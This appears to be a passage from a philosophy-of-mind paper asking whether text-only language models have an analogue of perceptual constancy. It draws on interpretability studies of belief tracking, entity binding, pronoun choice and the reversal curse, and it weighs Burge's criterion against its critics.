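A researcher could test this by giving the model two conflicting reports. Suppose a notice says that a bridge closed on Tuesday, but an automatic traffic log records cars crossing until midnight on Wednesday and none afterwards. The researcher asks when the notice says the bridge closed, and when it did close. The model should answer "Tuesday" and "Thursday", even when the researcher rewords or translates the notice. People in Arend and Reeves's color experiment did something similar when they matched either the hue of a patch or the paper it came from, depending on the instruction.

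The meaning of the notice is enough to answer the first question but gives the wrong answer to the second. Some current models can probably answer both, since GPT-6 Sol always preferred the claim from the source with the better record when two sources disagreed in a test by Zhang and colleagues. An experimenter could then look for an internal state that follows the second answer, and check whether changing it alters the model's answers about the bridge but not its answers about the notice. The log also reaches the model as text, so such a state might represent only what the reports jointly support. But it would differ from the meaning of the notice, which remains "Tuesday" whatever the log records.

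## Stability across viewpoint and across names for one thing

Ana texts Ben, "I left my keys in your car." Ben tells a friend, "She left her keys in my car." The two sentences describe the same situation, but they aren't paraphrases. If Ben repeated Ana's sentence word for word, he would be claiming that his own keys were in his friend's car. Conversely, if Ana writes "I am here" from the station and Ben writes it from the airport, the same string describes two different situations.

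A score for consistency under paraphrase can't cover sentences whose meaning depends on the speaker, because it rewards a model for interpreting "I am here" the same way every time. A model that tracks the situation being described should change its interpretation when only the speaker changes, and keep it when the speaker and the pronouns change together.

### Two speakers and two places to stand

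A change of pronoun is more like seeing one object from two places than a paraphrase is. Just as a visual angle depends on both an object's size and its distance, a pronoun depends on both the person it refers to and the person using it. Ben's car is "my car" when Ben is speaking, "your car" when Ana writes to Ben, and "his car" when Ana tells someone else. A reader who knows the speaker and the addressee can often work out whom the pronoun refers to. Paraphrase has no such rule, since a writer's choice between "closed" and "shut" doesn't indicate who is addressing whom.

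A car's outline changes a little with each step a person takes around it, but no sentence lies halfway between "my car" and "your car". Pronouns also have no geometry of projection, since "my" only picks out one role from a short list.

Millikan's account of signs helps explain what a text-only model is missing here. Bar-On's *Summary Notes* on Millikan's 2017 book *Beyond Concepts* gives the example of a can labeled "Spinach". The can is part of the sign, because the label alone doesn't indicate what contains spinach. In the same way, the time and place at which someone says "It's raining" are part of that sign. On this view, Ana and Ben produce two different signs when they write "I am here", although the string is the same. A model that receives only the string is missing the rest of the sign, which has to be supplied as more text, such as a name above the message or an address.

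Time and direction work similarly. "The plumber comes tomorrow", written on Monday, and "The plumber comes today", written on Tuesday, report the same visit. If Ana and Ben face each other across a table, a cup on Ana's left is on Ben's right. Directions given as numbers also allow some geometry. A cup 90 degrees to Ana's right is 60 degrees to her right after she turns 30 degrees toward it. A series of such reports, a few degrees apart, would be the closest equivalent in text to moving around an object. A model that tracked the cup should place it in the same spot each time.

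Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found a trace of a speaker's point of view inside Qwen3-32B. They used conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing fictional characters, each with a trait such as bravery or patience. Their probe could learn several separate ways in which the model's activations encode a trait, which they call slots. One slot carried the current character's trait, and another carried the previous character's. A third tended to carry the traits of earlier characters described by the current speaker, meaning the user's characters during the user's turns and the assistant's during the assistant's turns. This slot is therefore relative to whoever is speaking, as the word "I" is. But it tracks only who described a character, which is much less than identifying whose car "my car" is, and the evidence for it comes only from probes.

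### What each character has seen

Two people can also differ in what they have seen. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote short stories in which two characters each fill an opaque container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers asked the model what one of the characters believes a container holds. If neither character can see what the other is doing, the right answer to what Bob believes the cup holds is "unknown", although it contains coffee.

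One proposal is that Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the main model studied, marks each person, container and drink in a story as the first or second of its kind. If Carla fills a cup with coffee, the activation at the word "coffee" also receives the marks for Carla and the cup. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model matches their marks to the ones stored at "coffee" and retrieves the mark for "second drink". It then uses that mark to look up which drink was second.

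To test this, the researchers moved activations from a second story into the first. In the second story, Carla comes first and her cup holds tea. They took the activation at the last token before the answer in that story and put it into the first story, where the right answer was "coffee". When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activation carried the answer itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the first story, just as tea is in the second. At those layers the activation apparently carried "first drink" rather than the name of a drink.

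Adding a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" to a story should change the answer about Bob from "unknown" to "coffee". The researchers took the activations for a sentence saying that a character could see and substituted them for those of a sentence saying that the character couldn't. The answer changed as expected when they did this in layers 10 to 23. In later layers they also had to replace activations at the question, which suggests that the model uses the question to retrieve information from the sentence about who can see whom. Because each story had only two characters, they couldn't establish exactly what the model retrieves.

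These results are good evidence that a model can separate what a cup contains from what someone believes it contains. They show how the model succeeds but not how often, because Prakash and colleagues chose stories that it had answered correctly. The marks depend on the order of the text. If someone retells the story starting with Carla, her mark changes from second to first, although nothing in the restaurant has changed and the model's answer stays the same.

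### Linking the surgeon, she and Dr Okafor

A text might read, "The surgeon came in at six. She had slept badly. Dr Okafor asked for the chart." To tell whether Dr Okafor was tired, a reader has to decide whether "the surgeon", "she" and "Dr Okafor" refer to the same person. When expressions refer to the same thing, the relation between them is called *coreference*.

Someone who watches a surgeon take off a mask and gown has an easier task than a reader, because they can follow a continuous path from the masked figure to the unmasked one. According to Bar-On's notes, studies have found that people can keep track of an object by its location and path before they identify any of its qualities. Text has no such path, so the reader has to rely on grammar, general knowledge and which people the text has mentioned. "She" is probably the surgeon, because nobody else has appeared yet. Dr Okafor could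 be the surgeon or the anesthetist, and a careful reader would leave that open until later text shows which.

A language model makes such links partly through attention. Millière and Buckner give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention can connect "it" with "class". But a model can choose the right pronoun for other reasons. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied texts such as one about a technician who goes by "they" and a customer who goes by "she". The model then has to supply a pronoun for the technician. They tested for three mechanisms:

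| Mechanism | Pronoun for the technician |
|---|---|
| Use the pronoun the text linked to this technician | they |
| Use the most recent pronoun | she |
| Use the pronoun people stereotypically expect for a technician | he |

The researchers transferred parts of the activations between texts and found evidence of all three mechanisms in the models they examined this way. No single mechanism explained the behavior, but a combination accounted for 91% to 99.5% of predictions across ten models. The first mechanism tracks what the text reports about one technician, the second tracks word order, and the third tracks how people usually write about technicians. A right answer may therefore have little to do with the person. If the technician goes by "he", for example, the stereotype gives the right pronoun by luck. In an earlier study that Trinley and colleagues cite, adding one sentence about somebody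 else lowered accuracy by 34%, while people made almost no errors. The models in that study are well behind current ones, so the size of the drop may be out of date.

### Attaching facts to the right person

A model that has linked several expressions must also attach each fact to the right person. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early account of how models do this. In its main task, a text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives.

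They proposed that the model adds a *binding ID* to its activations for each name and each country. Alice and France get one ID, and Bob and Thailand get another. The activation for country *a* in pair *k* is roughly f(*a*) + b(*k*), where f(*a*) represents the country and b(*k*) is the pair's ID. As a toy example with single numbers, if France is 5, Thailand is 9, the first ID is 0.1 and the second is 0.2, the activations are 5.1 and 9.2. Adding 0.1 to the first and subtracting 0.1 from the second gives 5.2 and 9.1, so France now has Bob's ID and Thailand has Alice's.

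Feng and Steinhardt did the same with real activations in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging over many texts, then used that difference to swap the IDs. The table shows how often the model's answers still matched the original text.

| Change to the activations | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the IDs of the countries | 0% | 3% |
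| Swap the IDs of the people | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Change both by random amounts of the same size | 97% | 100% |

Either swap alone made the model answer as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Both together restored the original pairs, which would be hard to explain if the swaps had only damaged the activations. IDs from other tasks, such as one about colored shapes, also worked fairly well in this one. But Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

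Researchers still use the method, but some of the theory has not held up. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a similar test that swaps the IDs at the point where the question names a person. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that looking up a pair by its position works well only near the start and end of a long list. In the middle of a list of 20 groups, it accounted for only about 20% of one small model's behavior.

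The researchers separated the mechanisms with texts like this one: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The researchers moved the activation from the second question to the first. The answer "jam" would mean that the activation carried Ann's place in the list, "ale" that it carried her name, and "pie" that it pointed directly to the answer. They found all three, and an account combining them had 95% agreement with the model's predicted probabilities.

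Bogdan and Lindsey found another limit by giving models the sentence "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", followed by one in which Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks. When asked what Bob prepares, models as capable as GPT-4o often failed to answer "drinks". This wording seems to require the model to attach two facts to one token. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer correctly, so not all language models have this limit.

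Most of these experiments give each person only one name. They show how a model connects Dr Okafor with a fact about her, but not whether "Dr Okafor" and "the surgeon" come to share an ID when both refer to her. If they do, giving "Dr Okafor" a different ID should stop the model from applying to her what it read about the surgeon.

### A fact stored in one direction

So far the relevant facts have been in the model's context. A model can handle facts from training differently. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". When given the description, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time, but when given the name, it produced the right description only 0.1% of the time. The training data included 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the description before the name.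 A model can therefore recognize a fact in many wordings and still be unable to recall it in the reverse order.

"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son. This test is less clean, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what data GPT-4 was trained on, and its training may have discouraged it from identifying private individuals. GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact that appeared in its context. The failure is in recalling facts from training, so it is little evidence of how well a model tracks one person through a text in its context.

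Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions while keeping names intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added apparently empty statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice". This raised a small model's success at reversal from nearly zero to 50%, although it had seen none of the facts in reverse.

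The cause seems to be the order of the training text more than a failure to grasp relations. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on both orders nearly removes the gap, and that models understand what it means for one relation to be the inverse of another. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that even a standard model can learn reversal if the name of each person or thing is replaced with a single unique symbol. They suggest that an ordinary model represents a person differently when reading the name than when predicting it, and so fails to connect the two representations.

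A model may perform better without having a single representation of the fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied models that had learned to answer in both directions by filling in hidden words. The models seemed to have stored each fact twice. The activations for a fact and for its reverse were still far apart, and a simple classifier found no distinctive relation between them, though a more complicated relation could exist.

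By 2026 the gap was much smaller in leading models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts in the usual direction and 74% in reverse. When the model could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder than the usual ones, so it had stored the connection but had difficulty retrieving it. Reasoning before answering also helped. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes models that propose candidates and check each one against what they remember, as someone might guess "Tom Cruise" and then recall who his mother is. Strict reversal from memory remained difficult.

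A model is sometimes right not to reverse a statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B in a statement doesn't always give a valid inference. A model that inferred from "every surgeon is a doctor" that every doctor is a surgeon would be too stable, because it would treat two different claims as the same.

### When two names should stay apart

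The ancient Greeks called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus. Both are the planet Venus. The German philosopher Gottlob Frege asked how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" could be informative when "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial. He answered that each name has a *sense*, a way of presenting its object, and that someone can grasp both senses without knowing that they present the same thing.

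Millikan explains such cases without appealing to senses that all speakers share. As Bar-On describes this account, a person has two internal means of tracking one planet and stores what they learn through each separately, which involves no irrationality. The model that stored one fact twice is in a somewhat similar position, except that its separate representations are of a fact rather than a planet.

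A reader who hasn't learned that Hesperus is Phosphorus should treat them as separate things, and shouldn't conclude anything about Phosphorus from a text reporting that Hesperus has no moon. Once a reliable text identifies the two, facts about the planet should carry over from one name to the other. Facts about the names themselves never should, such as the fact that "Hesperus" has eight letters and "Phosphorus" has ten.

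Beliefs are the hardest case. Superman is Clark Kent, so if Superman flies, Clark Kent flies. But "Lois believes Superman flies" doesn't imply "Lois believes Clark Kent flies", because Lois doesn't know they are the same man. Some philosophers hold that the second report is literally true but misleading. Even they should expect a good reader to predict that Lois will call for Superman and not Clark Kent when she falls off a building. A model with complete stability across the two names would get this prediction wrong.

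The right pattern therefore depends on what the question is about:

| Question | Should the answer be the same under both names? |
|---|---|
| About the thing, before the text identifies the two | Not necessarily |
| About the thing, after a reliable identification | Yes |
| About the beliefs of someone who doesn't know | Not necessarily |
| About the names themselves | Not necessarily |

If the identification turns out to be false, the reader has to separate the facts again. One name can also refer to two things. "Jade" covers two different minerals, and a hospital may employ two doctors called Okafor. A model that treats the two doctors as one person will attribute one doctor's mistakes to the other.

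Famous examples are poor tests of whether a model follows this pattern, because its training text discusses them at length. A researcher could instead invent a ship that one port calls the *Kestrel* and another calls the *Marlin*. A cargo list shows that the *Kestrel* carries grain. If asked whether the *Marlin* carries grain, the model should say it can't tell. Once the story adds a harbor master's note that the two are one ship, the model should say yes. If the story also states that the pilot never saw the note, the model should not assume that the pilot expects grain on the *Marlin*. This last step combines coreference with the kind of belief that Prakash and colleagues studied.

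Perception has much the same limit. Someone who sees Venus after sunset in one season and before sunrise in another sees a bright point both times, and neither view shows that it is one planet. People had to work that out from how the two points moved over many months. So if a model keeps two names apart until it has evidence that they refer to the same thing, that does not show that it lacks something eyesight provides.

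## Whether these stabilities are perceptual constancies

Parallels like the one with Venus suggest an argument that text-only models meet Burge's requirement for objective representation:

1. Objective representation requires constancy.
2. Constancy is the capacity to represent a distal attribute as the same despite large variation in the proximal stimulus.
3. Text-only models give stable responses across large variation in the tokens they receive.
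4. What those responses track is distal.
5. Therefore, text-only models have the constancy that objective representation requires.

This conclusion does not by itself show that models represent things objectively. That would require the further premise that constancy is sufficient for objective representation, as well as necessary. Burge holds that it is both in the case of perception.

The opening premise is too broad. The thought that there is no greatest integer is objective in the sense that its truth doesn't depend on the thinker, but integers give off no light or sound for a constancy to work on. In *Perception*, Burge surveys several types of objectivity. He treats perception as one type, and as a source of more sophisticated types that it doesn't itself realize. The premise is more plausible if it concerns only the type that perception has.

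### Critics of Burge's criterion

In *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, Adams and Maher argue that constancy isn't enough for representation. They compare it with shivering, whose function is to indicate that the body's core temperature has dropped too far. Shivering can go wrong, since an animal could shiver while warm, but Burge wouldn't count it as representation because what it indicates is inside the animal. Adams and Maher ask why distance should matter. The image on the retina is as real as the table that causes it, so a system that responds to the table and not the image has distinguished one real thing from another, not reality from appearance.

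They also doubt that variation in the stimulus matters. A sphere, unlike a cube, has the same outline from every direction, but it would be odd if people could represent cubes and not spheres. They admit that the example isn't decisive, and the sphere's image does still shrink with distance. But if they are right, no amount of stability across paraphrase could by itself show that a model represents anything.

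Adams and Maher's own requirement is that a system must be able to change its behavior in response to its errors. A person who thinks "I should shut my mouth" can shut it, but a window that ought to be shut can't shut itself. Size constancy often produces predictable errors in perceived size, and the mechanism can't correct them. Adams and Maher suggest that social life might supply the missing means of correction. There is some evidence that adult vervet monkeys punish infants for false alarm calls and reward correct ones.

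This requirement is stricter than Burge's, but a language model may meet it more easily than a toad would. If a user objects that the bridge closed on Thursday, the model can change its later answers. Correction in post-training is a weaker case, because a separate procedure changes the model's weights, rather than the model correcting itself. Even in a chat, a model that gives way to every objection is responding to disapproval rather than inaccuracy, so a fair test would include users who object to correct answers.

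Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, doubts that the function of the constancies is to describe the world accurately. If vision delivered true sizes and shapes, the walls of a long hallway wouldn't seem to converge. In a 1902 experiment, Franz Hillebrand had people arrange black cords on a white table until the cords looked parallel, and they placed them so that the gap widened with distance. Springle also cites the psychologist Carl Granrud, who argues that things more than 3 m away look smaller with distance to both adults and children. Between the ages of 5 and 10, children learn to reason about this effect and can then report a distant object's real size fairly well or even overestimate it. On Granrud's account, size constancy at long range comes from judgment rather than perception.

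Simpler animals probably don't rely on judgment, but Springle finds little support for Burge in research on them either. Scientists who study the brains of frogs and toads discuss whether a response is appropriate, but they seldom discuss what a cell's activity means or whether it is mistaken. Springle therefore proposes that a perceptual state is a kind of instruction to act, and that it is appropriate if following it would satisfy one of the perceiver's needs.

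If people judge distant sizes by learned reasoning, a model's dependence on learned knowledge doesn't set it apart from them. But constancy would then no longer be evidence of objective representation in people or models. The new standard also refers to the perceiver's own needs, which makes it harder for a text-only model to meet, because it is difficult to name anything such a model needs in the way a frog needs food. For example, when a model advises a tenant about a broken boiler, the tenant needs the hot water, not the model.

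Buccella requires less for constancy and more for objectivity. Brain damage left a patient, D.F., unable to recognize objects' shapes by sight, yet D.F. can grasp bottles and catch balls. Buccella takes this as support for defining constancy by stable relations rather than by an object's own shape. For example, people can judge a rod's length by waving it, apparently because they feel how strongly it resists turning.

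On this view, a model might have constancy if it kept track of a stable relation, such as who owns which car. But Buccella holds that constancy is necessary but not sufficient for perceiving objectively. A perceiver must also be conscious of itself as a body among other things, and of those things as having sides it can't yet see. A text-only model has no body to move around an object, and nobody has established that it is conscious.

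### Whether constancy has to be sensory

In *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge describes perception as "a sensory capacity for objectified representation". *Origins of Perception* adds that perceiving involves tracking particular things in the environment and their attributes. If constancy has to be sensory in this way, the argument equivocates, because its premise about objectivity concerns sensory constancy while its premise about models concerns stable responses to text.

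Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision Language Models*, evaluated 33 models that take images in 253 experiments. In a test of this kind, a researcher can keep an object fixed and change its distance, its angle or the light on it, whereas a researcher testing a text-only model can change only the words.

Burge also regards constancy mechanisms as automatic and specialized, with separate ones for attributes such as shape, color and loudness. This is a weaker reason to exclude models, because human constancy only partly fits that description. Cohen reviews evidence that young infants, goldfish and honeybees have color constancy, and that people have it for objects they have never seen, so memory is not necessary. Yet people show better color constancy for familiar fruit and vegetables, so memory contributes. Cohen concludes that constancy is neither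 exclusively perceptual nor exclusively cognitive. A rule that excluded every contribution from memory would therefore exclude part of human constancy too.

Perceptual constancy also requires the object to be present. What a model recalls from training doesn't meet this condition, but a letter about a broken boiler is harder to classify. A particular boiler helped cause the letter, but the landlord may have replaced it since. Old starlight also comes from the past, but it keeps arriving, so someone who watches a star will eventually see it fade. Rereading the letter won't reveal that the boiler has changed. A boiler's control unit that keeps adding lines to the model's context is more like the star.

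Dretske's wider requirement, which allows stimuli of any kind to lead to one state about their common cause, avoids these difficulties, and text can meet it. But a detective's reasoning can meet it too, and nobody would call that perceptual constancy. A detective might conclude from a train ticket, a phone record and a witness that a suspect was in Leeds. This belief is about the suspect's whereabouts, not the ticket, and it would survive the loss of any one of the three pieces of evidence.

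The wider requirement therefore captures something that matters for objectivity, but a stability that meets it need not be perceptual. The wider requirement also weakens the argument's conclusion, because Burge's claim that constancy is sufficient for objective representation is about sensory systems and doesn't automatically extend to anything that maps many inputs to one state.

### Four questions about three kinds of stability

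Size constancy suggests four questions to ask about a model. Does the stability extend to new cases as well as practiced ones? Does the model also track what varies, as people do with distance? Does it use that information to work out what stays the same? And do its errors follow a pattern, as illusions do?

Human size constancy is imperfect. Suppose a 1.8 m adult stands 10 m away, and an observer adjusts a figure 5 m away until the two look equally tall. Perfect constancy would give 1.8 m, and matching the visual angles would give 0.9 m. An observer who chose 1.6 m would have gone (1.6 − 0.9) ÷ (1.8 − 0.9), or 78%, of the way from the visual-angle match to perfect constancy. Psychologists call this under-constancy, an error toward the proximal stimulus. A comparable error in a model would be toward the wording. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) cites evidence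 of this in models, whose sensitivity to surface wording and word order follows the statistics of their training text rather than the logic of what they read.

Stability across paraphrases best meets the requirement of being systematic. The best models that Kelly and colleagues tested were highly reliable across variants of text-only questions. Models also keep track of what varies, since they can reply in the language of the prompt and often recognize a writer's style. It is less clear whether they use the language or style to recover the meaning. The string "pain", which means bread in French, would make a good test, because a reader has to interpret it by the language around it, much as a visual system has to interpret an amount of light by the lighting. Researchers could switch a model's internal language features from French to English and check whether its interpretation changed from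 bread to suffering. The intervention on Claude 3.5 Haiku changed the language of the answer, which is a different effect. Some errors do resemble illusions, as when a model given an altered puzzle solves the familiar version, relying on an assumption that usually works.

Stability across viewpoint is structurally closest to size constancy, because a reader must combine a pronoun with the speaker's identity. Models track some aspects of viewpoint, such as which character in a story can see what another is doing. But when Prakash and colleagues changed that information inside a model, it affected the model's answers about what a character believed. The model was inferring a view of the situation from the situation and a viewpoint, whereas constancy requires inferring the situation from the view and the viewpoint.

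*Language captures rich information about perceptibility* describes a study with the same direction of inference, in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4, sighted people and people blind from birth judged how likely an observer at a given distance would be to see or hear something. A test could also run the inference in reverse, from what an observer can see to the size of the object. For example, a model could be told that Ana can only just read one sign from across the street, and that Ben, whose eyesight is equally good, can only just read another from a block away. Asked which sign has the larger letters, a model with something like size constancy should answer that Ben's does. If researchers could find the model's representation of Ben's distance and edit it to represent a distance shorter than Ana's, the answer should change to Ana's sign.

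It remains uncertain how systematic the stability across viewpoint is, because Prakash and colleagues studied only stories on which the model had answered correctly. The errors do show some pattern. When style conflicts with the markers of who is speaking, models tend to rely on style, which is usually a good guide.

Coreference is more like recognizing an individual than judging an attribute. Models link people with facts reliably in simple texts, but there is little evidence about their stability across names. A capable model can presumably keep track of which name a text used, but no rule lets a reader infer Venus from the name "Phosphorus" as a viewer can infer height from angle and distance. The reader needs a separate statement that links the two names, so even a perfect reader would have no counterpart to this part of size constancy. The errors do have a clear pattern, however, such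 as a preference for the most recent or the stereotypical pronoun.

| Question | Paraphrase | Viewpoint | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the stability systematic? | Largely, in the best models | Uncertain | Largely untested across names |
| Does the model track what varies? | Yes | In part | Probably |
| Does it use this to recover what stays the same? | Not shown | Not shown | No close equivalent |
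| Do the errors follow a pattern? | Some do | Some do | Yes |

The most important question is whether the system uses what varies, because this separates constancy from mere invariance. Cohen points out that a visual system needs to estimate the lighting even if it never computes a surface's own color.

The best evidence that models can do something similar comes from the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which involved another kind of variation. GPT-6 Sol used the sources' track records to decide which claim to accept. But the prompt stated the track records, whereas a visual system has to estimate the lighting.

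### Laws of optics and conventions of language

The laws of optics fix the visual angle of an adult at a given distance. The relation between text and what it describes depends instead on convention and on the writer's choices. English speakers use "boiler" for boilers by convention, and could have used it for kettles. A landlord with a broken boiler can report it, deny it or write about the rent.

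Convention is the lesser worry, because an arbitrary link can be very dependable once people have settled on it, as a boiler's fault codes show. Choice is more serious, because writers may have reasons to leave out or misstate a fact. But people can also interfere with what others see. In an example from Adams and Maher, a man hunting scorpions in the desert swings a net at a plastic one that a student has left under a rock as a prank. His visual system is working as usual, but it is wrong because of what the student chose to do.

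A more general reply is that a perceiver can't determine from the laws of optics alone which object produced an image. The same pattern of shading can come from a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. People tend to see the bump, because light usually comes from above. Burge calls principles of this kind *formation principles*, and Adams and Maher explain that they work by favoring causes that are likely in the perceiver's usual surroundings. The principle that light comes from above is not a law of nature, and a lamp on the floor is an exception to it.

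Some useful regularities even depend on what people choose to do. de Sá Pereira (2023), in *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, discusses Dretske's example of a speedometer that registers the rotation of a car's axle. If the tires are 0.6 m across and the axle turns 8 times a second, the car moves at 8 × π × 0.6, or about 15.1 m per second. If the owner fits tires 0.7 m across, the car moves at 17.6 m per second at the same rate of rotation, but the dial still reads 15.1. The speedometer still measures speed in cars with the tire size its makers assumed, even though its accuracy depends on that size.

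So it can't be an objection to models that they rely on regularities that hold only in some environments, or only because people keep to them. The remaining difference is that text responds less finely to the world than visual angle does. At a distance of 10 m, an adult 1.9 m tall takes up 10.9 degrees and one 1.8 m tall takes up 10.3, and every smaller difference in height changes the angle too. If the pressure in a boiler fell by a tenth, the landlord would probably write the same letter. Prose conveys only the differences its writer notices and cares to mention. This limits which attributes a model could track through prose, and how precisely, but it doesn't show that a model can track none.

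The reply also doesn't prove the premise about distal objects, because the stable item could still be the sentence's meaning or the writer's belief. Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that these models represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions, which their makers construct, and don't directly represent the world. On that view, a model might treat two paraphrases alike because both are appropriate in the same circumstances. But Ruyant applies theories of how scientific models represent their targets, so the claim concerns the language model as a whole. An activation inside it might still be about a boiler, just as a planner's notes for a street map can be about one house.

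### Three positions

Someone who keeps Burge's sensory condition will conclude that text-only models have no constancy, however well they do on the four questions. Someone who holds, in the spirit of Ruyant's account, that everything stable in a model concerns text will reach the same conclusion. Either way, the model's states wouldn't be objective in the way that perception is, though people could still learn truths from its output, as they can from a printed tide table that represents nothing to itself. Experiments could refute the claim that models track only text, but not a conclusion that follows from the definition of constancy. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* is more cautious than either position, since it treats language models as a test case for theories of representation and doesn't try to prove that they lack representation.

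A middle position is that models have an analogue of constancy without perceiving anything. They would do for things people report some of what vision does for things people see. Yetman's argument fits this position well because it allows text to connect a model to the world without implying that the model perceives. A state inside the model could then be objective in the sense that its correctness depends on the boiler, not on the wording of the letter. The model would still be connected to the boiler through people who had looked at it. This position requires the premise about distal objects to be true in at least some cases. It also requires an account of how much of constancy's structure an analogue must share, since a smoke alarm shares some of it.

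The most generous position is that constancy in a wide sense doesn't require senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière supply a main part of this position, though they don't put it in terms of constancy, when they argue that a model's states can be about the world independently of how people interpret them. De Sá Pereira supplies another part by defending biological functions. A tiger stalking a deer must track the deer's size and position while the image on the tiger's retina changes, and it would catch fewer deer if its perception became inaccurate. De Sá Pereira concludes, against Burge, that natural selection can give a state the function of tracking a distal cause accurately. If training can do the same, some of a model's states could be objective in the same sense as the tiger's, but researchers would have to show this for each state separately.

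A wide definition of constancy risks including too much. De Sá Pereira accepts Burge's complaint that Dretske's original theory makes representation trivial by extending it to bacteria, which merely react to what reaches them. A defender of wide constancy can avoid this problem by requiring a system to use information about what varies to recover what stays the same. Whether a text-only model's states are objective would then depend on tests like the one with Ana's and Ben's signs.
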